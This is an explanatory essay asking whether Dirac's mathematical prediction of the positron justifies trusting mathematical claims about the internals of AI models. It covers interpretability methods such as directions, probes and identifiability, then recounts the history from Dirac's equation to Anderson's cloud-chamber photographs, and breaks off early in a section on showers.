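# Does Dirac's prediction of the positron justify trusting mathematical claims about the inside of AI models?

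## What is being compared, and what does "unobservable" mean in each case?

The positron has the same mass as the electron and the opposite electric charge. It was the first antimatter found, and Paul Dirac had described it before anyone had recognised one. In 1928 he published an equation for the electron that combined quantum theory with special relativity. Awkwardly, it had solutions for an electron with negative energy as well as one with positive energy. CERN's *Dirac's equation predicts antiparticles* compares this to x² = 4, which both 2 and −2 solve. In *Quantised Singularities in the Electromagnetic Field*, Dirac (1931) interpreted the negative-energy solutions to mean that a new particle could exist, "unknown to experimental physics", which he called the anti-electron. In 1932 Carl Anderson saw its tracks in a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which charged particles leave visible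 trails, and named it the positron, as Quill recounts in *Material Objects Seen as Holes in Space by British Scientist*.

Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger field. Its practitioners study the numbers inside a trained AI system to work out how it produces its outputs, and they too use mathematics to say what is there. For example, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts such as "desperate" and "calm" as directions in the space of its internal numbers.

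Dirac's prediction and the claims about AI models both use mathematics to infer something that nobody can see directly. Whether Dirac's success is a reason to give the AI claims some credit depends a good deal on what each claim says exists and what prevents people from just checking.

### Networks, activations and directions

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training uses data to set the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Developers design the training process, but according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. A language model is a network that takes in text, cut into words or pieces of words (tokens), and computes how likely each possible next token is. The calculation runs through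 a series of layers. The numbers a network computes at one point in the calculation are called an activation, which researchers treat as a vector (an ordered list of numbers). Unlike the weights, activations change with every input.

Most language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position has a vector called the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Information from early layers can therefore persist into later ones.

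Many claims about what the residual stream contains start from the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that concepts such as sentiment or harmfulness correspond approximately to directions in it. One formal version, which *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) sets out, writes an activation $h$ as a sum:

$$h = b + \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k$$

Here $b$ is a vector that does not depend on the input, each $v$ is a direction that stands for something interpretable, and each $\alpha$ is the amount of that direction present on this input.

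Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a residual stream had only three numbers in it (real ones have thousands). On a cheerful sentence the activation is (3, 1, 2). Researchers have a candidate direction for positive sentiment, (0.6, 0.8, 0). To read off how much positive sentiment is present, they multiply matching entries and add:

$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 = 2.6$$

For a gloomy sentence, the activation is (−1, 0.5, 2), and the same sum gives −0.2. "Reading a direction" just means computing this sum, which is called a projection.

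Sofroniew and colleagues did this at full scale. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character experiences that emotion. They recorded the residual stream from the fiftieth token onwards, averaged it over all the stories for one emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. They then removed directions along which emotionally neutral text also varied, which gave them the vector for that emotion. To test the vectors, they projected activations from new text onto them. In one test, they changed only the number in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The emotion readings changed with the dose, which is some evidence that the vectors track what a message means and not just which words are in it.

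People in the field would call each of these emotions a *feature*, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers sometimes use the word for a property in the text or the world, such as positive sentiment, and sometimes for the thing inside the network that stands for that property. Philosophers call the property the *content* of a representation and the thing that stands for it the *vehicle*. In the toy example, positive sentiment is the content and (0.6, 0.8, 0) is the supposed vehicle. The distinction matters because a researcher can be right that a model distinguishes cheerful text from gloomy text but wrong about which internal direction represents that difference.

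A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out a step or task, such as working out whose name should complete a sentence about one person giving a book to another. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many researchers informally assume that activations encode features, that successive layers combine features in circuits, and that the circuits form algorithms that people can understand to some degree.

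A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen property from activations. The simplest kind adds a constant to the projection above and converts the result into a probability. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts sentiment from a model's twelfth layer with 92% accuracy. This shows that sentiment is *decodable* there, meaning that an outside observer can extract it, but not that the model uses it.

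### An undetected particle and an undetermined description

Philosophers and scientists mean different things by "unobservable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* explains that philosophers call a thing observable if people could perceive it with their unaided senses under good conditions, so planets are observable and protons aren't. Scientists generally use the word for anything an instrument can detect. The positron will always be unobservable in the philosophers' sense, but in the scientists' sense it was observable and had just not been detected until 1932.

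Dirac could also explain why nobody had found an anti-electron. Anti-electrons would quickly meet electrons and vanish, so he did not expect to find any in nature. Two gamma rays of at least half a million volts each could create an electron and an anti-electron when they collided, but the chance of this was negligible with the sources of the day. Anti-electrons made in a high vacuum, however, would be "quite stable and amenable to observation". The theory therefore gave the undetected particle a mass, a charge and some conditions under which it should be observable. By contrast, Dirac expected the background, a uniform sea of negative-energy electrons in which the anti-electron was a hole, to be "completely unobservable".

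A neural network has no hidden part of this kind. Anyone with the weights can read them all, record every activation on any input, and rerun the network with one number changed. Sharkey and colleagues say this level of access is not possible with biological minds. But it does not amount to understanding, as Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary on the emotion study, points out: "all the components are inspectable, but the principles of their collective function are unclear".

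The toy activation shows how that can be. The vector (3, 1, 2) is

$$3\,(1,0,0) + 1\,(0,1,0) + 2\,(0,0,1)$$

and it is also

$$2\,(1,1,0) + 1\,(1,-1,0) + 2\,(0,0,1).$$

Someone who attaches concepts to the directions on the first line will report three units of one concept and one of another, while someone who prefers the second line will report two units of a third concept and one of a fourth. Both sums are exact, so the three numbers alone aren't enough to choose between them. Researchers might be able to choose by looking at how activations vary over many inputs, what later layers do with them, or how the output changes when they alter one. That would be evidence about which description fits the computation better, whereas Anderson had evidence that a particle existed.

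In statistics, an explanation is *identifiable* if the available evidence singles it out from the others under consideration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations are not identifiable for common interpretability questions, even with a full record of the computation. Williams and colleagues question whether there has to be a single right explanation. For example, biologists can describe a nerve cell as firing, or describe the ion channels that open and close when it fires, and accepting one description doesn't mean rejecting the other.

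"The direction for positive sentiment" may not pick out a single mathematical object. Suppose someone re-expresses the first coordinate of the toy vector in units half the size, so that the 3 becomes a 6. Nothing about the network has changed. A probe with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) now has to halve its first weight to 0.3 to keep giving 2.6. But researchers also add directions to an activation to push the model's output towards a concept, and a direction used this way has to double its first entry to 1.2. The same list of numbers therefore becomes (0.3, 0.8, 0) when used as a probe and (1.2, 0.8, 0) when added to an activation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that anyone who makes one should say which changes to the numbers count as mere changes of description.

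The methods also differ in how easily they produce a positive result. A physicist can look for a positron track in a cloud chamber and find none. Averaging activations over two groups of texts and subtracting practically always produces a vector, whatever the groups are, so the vector's existence is not yet a discovery. This is why the further checks in the emotion study matter. Without them, the vector could be an *artefact*, a result that comes from the method rather than the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It includes a similar test of BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random so that it had learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe could still tell positive from negative to some extent, presumably because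 traces of the original words survive processing by random weights.

The two cases partly overlap. A theorist can derive that a network should contain some structure before anyone has checked, and until someone does, the structure is undetected in much the way the anti-electron was. But checking usually means running a program rather than waiting for better gamma-ray sources, and disagreement about what the result means tends to begin after the check.

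### Trust to do what?

Saying that Dirac's success justifies some trust in mathematical claims about networks could mean at least three things, which require very different amounts of evidence.

Trusting a mathematical claim about the inside of an AI model could mean judging it worth testing. Philosophers of science call this *pursuit*, a term they owe largely to Larry Laudan, who in 1977 separated the decision to work on a theory from the decision to treat it as true. A researcher can think a claim is probably false and still consider it worth a month of work. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) explains why the two decisions need to be separate. A new theory nearly always has less support than its established rivals, so if scientists only worked on the best-supported theory, no new one would get the chance to gain support. When Marshall and Warren first proposed that bacteria cause peptic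 ulcers, most research favoured stomach acid as the cause, but their idea was worth working on before there was enough evidence to accept it.

Trust could also mean relying on a claim for some limited purpose. Laudan, quoted in *Rationally warranted promise* (2025), observed that many theories deal with ideal cases, which scientists use without either believing in them or rejecting them. A physicist in 1931 could have used Dirac's equation to calculate the behaviour of atoms while doubting that anti-electrons existed. Similarly, a company could use the projection onto the "desperate" vector as an alarm that sends certain conversations to a human reviewer. The alarm would have to keep working on the conversations that actually come in, even if the direction isn't part of how the model computes. That can't be taken for granted, since Joshi and colleagues cite probes that failed when the inputs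 changed in character, and edits to models that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question.

The third meaning is belief that the anti-electron exists, or that the model itself computes with this direction. People who believe such a claim also form expectations about situations nobody has tested. For example, someone convinced that a model represents desperation along one known direction might be reassured by a low reading in an unfamiliar setting. That reassurance would be unfounded if the direction only correlated with desperation in the texts used to find it.

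An argument from the positron could justify one of these attitudes but not another. Fischer quotes the philosopher Ernan McMullin as saying that a theory's promise for future research "tells us nothing of its epistemic status", and that the more promising a theory is, the more untested suggestion it may contain. The attitudes are also easy to confuse. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half were worded in a way that could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

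Scientific realists hold that we should believe our best theories, including what they say about things nobody can perceive. Traditional instrumentalists treat those parts of a theory as tools for predicting what people can perceive. Bas van Fraassen, who defends *constructive empiricism*, takes them literally but holds that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is "empirically adequate", meaning correct about what is observable (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructive Empiricism*). This disagreement about what lies beyond perception doesn't carry over neatly to neural networks, because nobody disputes that the activations are there. Someone can accept every recorded activation value and still reject realism about *features*, the view that features are parts of the network's own computation as well as useful descriptions of it.

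## How did Dirac get from an equation to a new particle?

Dirac took more than three years to interpret solutions of his 1928 equation as the anti-electron, a particle like the electron but with positive charge. In 1928 he rejected those solutions. From late 1929 he thought they pointed to the proton, the positive particle that forms the nucleus of hydrogen, and he gave up that idea only after he and several other physicists had worked out its implications. Short accounts usually skip these steps. The Nobel Prize website's page *Paul A.M. Dirac*, for instance, goes straight from the equation to the positively charged particle.

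### Taking a square root with matrices

In special relativity, the energy $E$ of a free particle with mass $m$ and momentum $p$ satisfies

$$E^2 = p^2c^2 + m^2c^4$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Only the square of the energy appears, so if $E$ satisfies the relation, so does $-E$.

Quantum mechanics describes an electron by a wave function, from which physicists calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. To get an equation for the wave function, they replace the energy by a rate of change in time and the momentum by a rate of change in space. Making these replacements directly in the relation above gives the Klein–Gordon equation, which several physicists published in 1926. This equation is second order in time, meaning it contains the rate of change of a rate of change.

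Dirac (1928), in *The Quantum Theory of the Electron*, objected that this equation could give probabilities for the electron's position but not for its momentum or anything else. The general rules for probabilities required an equation of first order in time, so that the wave function at one moment would determine it at all later moments. Relativity treats time and space alike, so if energy appeared only to the first power, momentum had to as well.

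In one dimension, the simplest equation of this kind is

$$E = \alpha\,pc + \beta\,mc^2$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are still unknown. Squaring it has to give back the relativistic relation. The square is

$$E^2 = \alpha^2p^2c^2 + (\alpha\beta + \beta\alpha)\,p\,mc^3 + \beta^2m^2c^4$$

so $\alpha^2$ and $\beta^2$ must both equal 1, and $\alpha\beta + \beta\alpha$ must equal 0. Ordinary numbers can't do this. For them the last condition means that $2\alpha\beta = 0$, so one of the two is zero, and its square isn't 1. Matrices (tables of numbers with their own rule of multiplication) can, because the product of two matrices may depend on their order. Two matrices *anticommute* if swapping them changes the sign of the product. This pair does, and each squares to 1:

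$$\alpha = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \beta = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad \alpha\beta = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = -\beta\alpha$$

The energy is now a matrix too:

$$\begin{pmatrix}mc^2&pc\\pc&-mc^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The values that the particle's energy can take are the eigenvalues of this matrix. A number is an eigenvalue if there is some pair of numbers, not both zero, that the matrix simply multiplies by it. Choose units so that $mc^2$ is 3 and $pc$ is 4. Multiplying the pair (2, 1) by the matrix gives

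$$(3\times2 + 4\times1,\; 4\times2 - 3\times1) = (10, 5)$$

which is 5 times (2, 1). The pair (1, −2) becomes (−5, 10), which is −5 times (1, −2). The two energies are therefore 5 and −5. For any mass and momentum they are

$$E = \pm\sqrt{p^2c^2 + m^2c^4}$$

as Calogeracos and Dombey, in *History and Physics of The Klein Paradox*, also find from a two-by-two version of the equation. Dirac's equation was of first order, but it still had the negative root.

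In three dimensions, Dirac needed four anticommuting matrices, one for each component of the momentum and one for the mass. No more than three two-by-two matrices can all anticommute with one another, and Wolfgang Pauli had already used such a set to describe the electron's spin. Dirac later recalled that he eventually saw no need to stick to two rows and columns (quoted in Bacelar Valente, *The Dirac Equation and Its Interpretations*). Four-by-four matrices were enough, and they gave the wave function four components. *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics* (Gottfried, 2010) reports that Dirac once told Niels Bohr he was trying to take the square root of a matrix, which Bohr thought strange until the proofs of the paper arrived.

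An electron at rest has an energy of either $mc^2$ or $-mc^2$, and momentum only moves the two values further apart. Between them is a gap of $2mc^2$ in which a free electron has no states at all. For an electron $mc^2$ is about 0.511 MeV, so the gap is about 1.022 MeV. (One MeV is the energy an electron gains in crossing a million volts.)

### Half the solutions too many

Dirac wrote the 1928 paper to explain why atoms had twice as many energy states as quantum mechanics predicted for a point-like electron. Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck had proposed in 1925 that the electron has a spin, an angular momentum of half a quantum, and acts as a magnet of a particular strength. This fitted the spectra, and Pauli added it to the theory as an assumption in 1927, but nobody could explain why the electron had these properties.

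Dirac derived the electron's spin from his equation without having assumed it. He squared the equation for an electron in an electromagnetic field, compared the result with the Klein–Gordon equation, and found an extra term for the energy of a small magnet. The magnet's strength was exactly what Goudsmit and Uhlenbeck had assumed for the spinning electron. He also found that the electron's orbital angular momentum was not conserved by itself, but the total was conserved once he added half a quantum of spin.

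Dirac's equation also accounted for the *fine structure* of hydrogen, the small splittings of its spectral lines. Erwin Schrödinger had tried a relativistic wave equation before Dirac and abandoned it because it gave the wrong splittings. Dirac calculated the energy levels only approximately, but Bacelar Valente recounts that within weeks Charles Darwin (a physicist and grandson of the naturalist) and Walter Gordon had separately solved Dirac's equation exactly. Their answer was identical to a 1915 formula that agreed well with experiment.

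These successes made the negative-energy solutions much harder to dismiss. The Klein–Gordon equation has them too, but according to *Diagnosing disagreements* (Creţu, 2020), physicists had not studied them carefully there because that equation had theoretical problems and gave the wrong fine structure for hydrogen.

Early in the 1928 paper, Dirac pointed out that some solutions of the Klein–Gordon equation have negative energy and move as a particle of charge $+e$ would, where the electron's charge is $-e$. In classical physics one can leave such solutions out, because a particle's energy changes smoothly and never crosses the gap between positive and negative energies. A quantum electron can jump across that gap, and its charge would then seem to change from negative to positive, "a phenomenon which has not been observed". Dirac wrote that he would not deal with this problem, and that his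 theory was therefore "still only an approximation". A few pages later he rejected half of his equation's solutions because they were for a particle of charge $+e$. The remaining half still gave twice as many solutions as the non-relativistic theory, which matched the doubling seen in atoms.

Dirac doubted another piece of the mathematics in the same paper. Squaring the equation had produced a magnetic term and an electric term containing an imaginary number. He doubted that the electric term had any physical meaning, because it had appeared only when he multiplied up the equation "in an artificial way".

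Dirac expected jumps to negative energy to be extremely rare, but Werner Heisenberg soon showed that they would be much more common than that. At the end of 1928 Oskar Klein found an especially bad case. He considered an electron running into a sudden step in electric potential that repels it. If the step is too high for the electron to climb, quantum mechanics normally has the wave function die away exponentially beyond the edge. With Dirac's equation and a high enough step, the electron can carry on along the far side in a negative-energy state. Calogeracos and Dombey give the formula for the fraction that gets through. For an infinitely high step it becomes

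$$T = \frac{4\kappa}{(1+\kappa)^2},\qquad \kappa = \sqrt{\frac{E + mc^2}{E - mc^2}}$$

The electron in the example above, with an energy of 5 and an $mc^2$ of 3, has $\kappa = 2$. Eight ninths of such electrons would pass through an infinitely high barrier. This is the *Klein paradox*. (Many books give that name to a different result, in which more electrons bounce back than arrive. Calogeracos and Dombey point out that Klein didn't write this. It comes from choosing the wrong sign for the momentum beyond the step, which Pauli had warned him about.)

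The equation could not keep electrons out of the negative-energy states, and Dirac could not simply remove those states from the theory, because they were needed to calculate how electrons scatter light. In that calculation, physicists add up contributions from all the intermediate states the electron might pass through. The *Klein–Nishina formula*, which Klein and Yoshio Nishina derived from Dirac's equation for this process, relied on negative-energy states as well as positive ones. At low energies, physicists already had a trusted formula named after J. J. Thomson. Oppenheimer (1930), in *On the Theory of Electrons and Protons*, noted that deriving this formula from Dirac's theory also made explicit use of jumps to negative energy.

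### The filled sea

Dirac needed a way to keep the negative-energy states while stopping electrons from falling into them. The energies of these states have no lower limit, so electrons could otherwise keep dropping to lower levels forever. *Relativistic quantum mechanics and quantum field theory* (2025) points out that the total energy of electronic matter could then become negative infinity.

Hermann Weyl had suggested in 1929 that the two extra components of the wave function might describe the proton. Dirac did not think a negative-energy electron could itself be a proton. Such an electron would have less energy the faster it moved and would have to absorb energy to come to rest, and no known particle behaves that way. But Weyl's idea led him to a different proposal, which he sent to Bohr on 26 November 1929.

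Dirac proposed that electrons already occupy the negative-energy states. Pauli's *exclusion principle*, which physicists already used to explain how electrons arrange themselves in atoms, allows at most one electron in each state, so ordinary electrons cannot fall into the occupied ones. This proposal is called *hole theory* because an empty negative-energy state is a hole among the filled ones. If the missing electron would have had an energy of −5 and a charge of −1, its absence raises the total energy by 5 and the total charge by 1. The hole therefore looks like a particle with positive energy and positive charge. If an ordinary electron drops into it, both disappear and their energy leaves as light.

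The calculations of light scattering also still worked, which they wouldn't have if Dirac had deleted the negative-energy states. An electron can no longer pass through one of these states on its way to its final state, because another electron already occupies it. But that other electron can absorb the light and jump straight to the final state, and the original electron can drop into the hole and emit the outgoing light. The result is indistinguishable from that of the process the exclusion principle forbids, and Dirac found that the replacement process contributed exactly what had been lost.

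Other parts of the picture needed assumptions that did not come from the equation. A sea of infinitely many electrons should produce an enormous electric field everywhere, so Dirac assumed that only departures from the completely filled state count as charge. Oppenheimer argued that the theory still required an infinite density of positive charge to balance the sea. Oldofredi and Esfeld (2019), in *Observability, Unobservability and the Copenhagen Interpretation in Dirac's Methodology of Physics*, classify the sea as unobservable by construction. They contrast it with Dirac's 1927 praise of quantum mechanics for dealing "essentially only with observable quantities".

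Bohr thought none of this was necessary. He replied on 5 December that Klein had used the idea of an electric potential in conditions where it no longer applied, and that the problem would not arise in any of the theory's successful applications. He had a point about Klein's step. In 1931 Fritz Sauter replaced the abrupt step with a gradual slope and found that electrons passed through easily only if the potential rose by about $2mc^2$ within roughly $10^{-12}$ metres. For gentler slopes, transmission was exponentially small. Dirac's reply to Bohr, four days after Bohr's letter, was instead about the scattering of light. If the negative-energy states had no physical meaning, he wrote, "one cannot see how the scattering can occur". This seems the better argument, since light scatters off electrons under ordinary conditions, where the theory should apply.

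Bohr and Dirac also disagreed about whether to give up conservation of energy. Bohr had suggested that energy might not be strictly conserved in some nuclear processes, and that this might solve the problem of the negative energies. Dirac told him he would "prefer to keep rigorous conservation of energy at all costs".

Dirac supposed that all but a few of the negative-energy states were full, and he wrote to Bohr about the empty ones that "these holes I believe to be the protons". This was a natural guess for a positively charged hole, because most physicists then thought that matter consisted only of electrons and protons. It would also have reduced the two kinds of particle to one. But a proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron. Dirac admitted that he couldn't explain this, though he hoped that a proper theory of how electrons interact would let him calculate the ratio. According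 to the encyclopedia entry *Dirac, Paul*, he held on to the idea for more than a year, although Bohr and most other physicists rejected it.

### Why the holes could not be protons

In the simple form of the theory, a hole has the same mass as an electron. An electron at rest in the sea has an energy of $-mc^2$, where $m$ is the electron's mass, so removing it leaves a hole with a rest energy of $+mc^2$. Dirac hoped that interactions between the electrons, which this calculation ignores, would make the hole heavier. Before Dirac's paper was published, Heisenberg had roughly calculated the interaction and concluded that the masses had to be equal. In 1931 Weyl published a proof that the equality followed from the symmetry of the equation.

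Dirac had noticed a simpler, related symmetry in 1928. Replacing every $i$ in the Klein–Gordon equation with $-i$ gives the same equation with $-e$ in place of $e$ and the mass unchanged. Weyl's proof showed that a hole could not be as heavy as a proton, which refuted an idea he had helped to start. In a footnote to *Discussion of the infinite distribution of electrons* (1934), Dirac gave the mass as his only reason for having abandoned protons.

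In his letter of February 1930, quoted above, Robert Oppenheimer, then in Pasadena, gave several other reasons to doubt that the holes were protons. If a proton is a hole, it scatters low-energy light when an electron from the sea jumps up and then falls back into the hole. The same mathematical quantities determine how often this happens and how often an electron scatters light, so protons should scatter light as strongly as electrons do. But by Thomson's formula, their scattering should be weaker by the square of the mass ratio, a factor of over three million. Interactions between the electrons would not remove this discrepancy, because they would change both kinds of scattering in the same way.

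His most damaging objection was about annihilation. If protons are holes, the electrons around them should fall in. Oppenheimer's *Two Notes on the Probability of Radiative Transitions* (1930) contains the full calculation, which puts the average lifetime of an electron at

$$T \approx \frac{5\times10^{10}}{n}\ \text{seconds}$$

where $n$ is the number of protons in a cubic centimetre. With $n = 10^{25}$, an electron would last about $5\times10^{-15}$ seconds. Oppenheimer knew that the calculation was shaky in one respect. In Dirac's theory an electron at rest releases $2mc^2$, or about 1 MeV, when it falls into a hole at rest, but the annihilation of an electron and an actual proton should release about 939 MeV. He tried putting the larger energy into the formula. The lifetime went up a million times, to $5\times10^{-9}$ seconds, and was still, as he put it, "absurdly short".

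Dirac and Igor Tamm, who was corresponding with him from the Soviet Union, also worked on the problem. The 1931 paper cites all three physicists for the conclusion that annihilation would be far too frequent to fit the known stability of matter. No one had to do an experiment to find this out. The stability of atoms was about as well known as any fact in physics, but it took a difficult calculation to show that it counted against the theory.

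### The anti-electron

As a remedy, Oppenheimer had proposed in his letter that physicists go back to treating the electron and the proton as independent particles, and assume that all the negative-energy states are full. This would still stop electrons from falling and keep the scattering formulas. It would also leave no holes, and he did not suggest that there might be any.

In 1931 Dirac adopted the idea of a completely filled sea and asked what a hole would be, "if there were one". He now accepted that it would have the electron's mass, so it had to be a new particle, the anti-electron. Calculations had shown that holes and electrons would rapidly annihilate. That had ruled out protons as the holes, since every atom contains protons, but it was a good explanation of why nobody had found an anti-electron.

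Making a positron means reversing annihilation. Lifting an electron from the top of the sea to the lowest positive-energy state takes $2mc^2$, or 1.022 MeV. When an electron falls into a hole in empty space, it must emit at least two photons to conserve both energy and momentum, so the reverse process needs two gamma rays to meet. If they share the energy equally, each needs 0.511 MeV, which is the half a million volts in Dirac's paper. Dirac considered the chance of success negligible at the time. He estimated that it was of the same order as the chance of a collision between two spheres the size of a classical electron (a few times $10^{-15}$ metres across).

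Dirac applied the same reasoning to protons. They presumably also had negative-energy states, all full, and a hole in these would be an anti-proton. But he conceded that theory could not explain why electrons and protons should differ. He could no longer hope to calculate the ratio of their masses or to reduce the two particles to one, and his theory now had four particles.

Dirac's 1931 discussion of the anti-electron takes up about a page in the introduction to a paper mainly about isolated magnetic poles. He presented it as a small example of a general method of improving a theory's mathematics first and then looking for physical things that its new features might describe. The historian Aaron Sidney Wright argues that mathematical beauty did influence how Dirac developed hole theory, but that the surviving letters contradict the picture of a lone genius. Much of the 1931 argument came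 from Heisenberg, Weyl, Tamm and Oppenheimer, which supports Wright's second point.

### What the equation did not supply

Dirac's method sounds as though the mathematics does most of the work. Writing out the premises of the 1931 argument gives a different impression.

| Premise | Kind | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| $E^2 = p^2c^2 + m^2c^4$ | Physical, from relativity | The relation to take a root of |
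| The equation is of first order in time and space | Physical, from quantum probabilities and relativity | The form of the equation |
| Four anticommuting matrices need at least four rows, and both signs of energy appear | Mathematical | The extra solutions |
| Electrons can jump across the gap | Physical, from quantum mechanics | A reason not to ignore the extra solutions |
| Electrons do not turn positive or fall without limit | Known fact | The need for something to stop them |
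| Two electrons never share a state | Physical, from Pauli | A way to stop them |
| A completely filled sea has no observable effect | Physical, assumed for the purpose | An empty-looking vacuum |
| A hole has the same mass as an electron | Mathematical, once one accepts hole theory | The case against protons, and the new particle's mass |
| Electrons fall into holes very quickly | Calculated from the theory | The case against protons, and the reason nobody had seen an anti-electron |
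| Ordinary matter is stable | Known fact | The completely filled sea |
| Energy and momentum are conserved | Physical | The recipe with two gamma rays |

Several very good physicists accepted all the mathematics in this table without arriving at an anti-electron. Working with the same equation, Dirac discarded the extra solutions in 1928, Weyl assigned them to the proton, Bohr took them as a sign that people were using the theory outside its proper range, and Oppenheimer filled the sea of negative-energy states but went no further. The philosopher Thomas Pashby, whom Creţu quotes, writes that in hole theory negative-energy solutions were "not enough to predict anti-matter", because electrons also had to occupy every one of those states before the holes would have physically reasonable properties. Physicists later gave up the premise of a filled sea.

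The proton episode is perhaps the best evidence. By the start of 1930 Dirac had the equation, the exclusion principle and the holes, and he still wrongly identified the holes as protons. When he submitted the new paper in May 1931, the equation was the same, but he now had a proof about the holes' mass and several calculations of the annihilation rate. He could compare these with the well-known facts that protons are heavy and matter lasts.

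Even then, Dirac had argued only that anti-electrons could exist. His theory also allowed a world in which electrons filled every negative-energy state and nothing ever knocked one out, and that world would contain no anti-electrons. Physicists needed experiments to find out whether there were any.

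## Why did physicists hesitate to accept the positron once it had been photographed?

Carl Anderson photographed a positron at Caltech on 2 August 1932, fourteen months after Dirac submitted his paper on the anti-electron. Leading physicists argued about it until the end of 1933. Some doubted that such a light positive particle existed, because several ordinary effects can produce a misleading track. Others were willing to accept the particle but not Dirac's idea that it was a hole in a sea of negative-energy electrons, and more photographs were unlikely to change their minds.

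### Reading a track

A cloud chamber contains a gas saturated with moisture. When the gas suddenly expands, it cools, and droplets form along the trail of ions (charged atoms and molecules) that a fast charged particle leaves behind. A magnetic field bends the particle's path. The direction of the bend depends on both the sign of the charge and the direction of travel, so a positive particle moving down leaves the same curve as a negative particle moving up.

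The tightness of the curve gives the momentum $p$. For a particle with one unit of charge,

$$pc = 300\,B\,r$$

where $pc$ is in electronvolts, the field $B$ is in gauss and the radius $r$ is in centimetres. Anderson's field was 15,000 gauss, and he had put a lead plate 6 millimetres thick across the middle of the chamber. The track of 2 August crossed the plate. Its radius was about 14 cm below the lead and 5 cm above it, so $pc$ was about 63 MeV below and 23 MeV above. A particle loses energy in lead, so this one must have been moving upwards, and an upward-moving particle that curved this way had to be positive.

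The only known positive particle with one unit of charge was the proton. A proton with the momentum measured above the plate would have a kinetic energy of

$$\frac{(pc)^2}{2mc^2} = \frac{22.5^2}{2\times 938} \approx 0.27\ \text{MeV}$$

which Anderson (1933), in *The Positive Electron*, gives as 300,000 volts. From earlier measurements, physicists knew that such a proton stops after about 5 mm of air. This particle had travelled more than 5 cm without its curvature noticeably changing.

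Anderson considered other explanations. Two unrelated electrons might have left tracks that lined up at the plate. But a sharp track with this much curvature appeared in only about one in 500 exposures, and the two electrons would have had to arrive within about a fiftieth of a second of each other. A single electron might have come down through the plate, but then it would have gained energy in the lead, entering with 20 MeV and leaving with 60. Or a photon might have knocked two particles out of the lead, one up and one down, but the upper one would still be a light positive particle.

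The evidence for a light positive particle was therefore good, but its mass had been measured only crudely. From 15 such tracks in 1,300 photographs, Anderson could conclude only that the particle's charge was less than twice the electron's and its mass less than about twenty times the electron's. Dirac had predicted that its mass would equal the electron's.

### Electrons going the wrong way

Before he had the plate, Anderson misread most of his positive tracks. By November 1931 he had a dozen good pictures, with as many positive as negative particles, according to the historian Xavier Roqué (*Positron, Discovery of*). The positive ones should have been protons, but many left too few ions for a particle that heavy. Anderson suggested that they were electrons moving up. He recalled in a 1979 interview (Anderson and Lyle) that his supervisor, Robert Millikan, called this ridiculous and insisted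 that they were protons. Both men were wrong about most of the tracks. In *Cosmic-Ray Positive and Negative Electrons* (Anderson, 1933), which reports droplet counts along the tracks, Anderson concluded that most of the positive particles were positrons moving down, although the one in his famous photograph was moving up.

Anderson later said that he put in the plate to settle this argument. Leone and Robotti (2012), in *An uninvited guest*, point out that in his June 1932 paper he gave a different reason, which was to see how lead scattered cosmic rays. At the time he took the positive particles moving down to be protons, and he expected to tell them from electrons moving up by measuring how many ions each left. His September 1933 paper gives both reasons.

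Physicists also worried about the apparatus. If the gas in a chamber moves, it can bend a straight track. According to Roqué, whom Creţu quotes, Millikan at first dismissed Anderson's conclusions as an artefact, which led Anderson to check for turbulence. Everett Cox, the student who developed the film, feared that someone had reversed it, which would make an electron look positive (Cowan, 1982, *The Picture That Was Not Reversed*). In his later survey of particle energies, Anderson excluded eleven tracks that moving air had distorted. He also opened the shutter just before the droplets formed, so that the photograph would show whether any fell.

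In Paris, Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot had photographed positrons that April without recognising them. They were studying the mixture of neutrons and gamma rays that beryllium gives off when alpha particles from polonium hit it. Some tracks looked just like electron tracks but curved the opposite way, and Curie and Joliot took them for electrons travelling towards the source. Creţu, following Roqué, says they disregarded the tracks as artefacts. This is a little unfair, because they published the observation and sent a photograph to Niels Bohr (Leone and Robotti, 2010, *Frédéric Joliot, Irène Curie, and the early history of positron (1932-33)*). Bohr suggested that the electrons came from the chamber walls, or that the magnetic field outside the chamber had turned them round. Curie and Joliot replied that the particles had too much energy to have come through the walls, but then let the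 matter drop.

They had lead between the source and the chamber to filter the radiation, but no plate inside the chamber to show which way a particle was going. Only two light charged particles were known, so an electron going the wrong way was a reasonable guess. By the time Bohr saw Anderson's evidence, he had already explained away similar tracks.

### Showers

Anderson announced his result in *Science* in September 1932, without a picture. Millikan had recommended the journal because it published quickly, but many physicists did not read it. Anderson's friend Edwin McMillan, a physicist, asked him what sort of nonsense he was writing.

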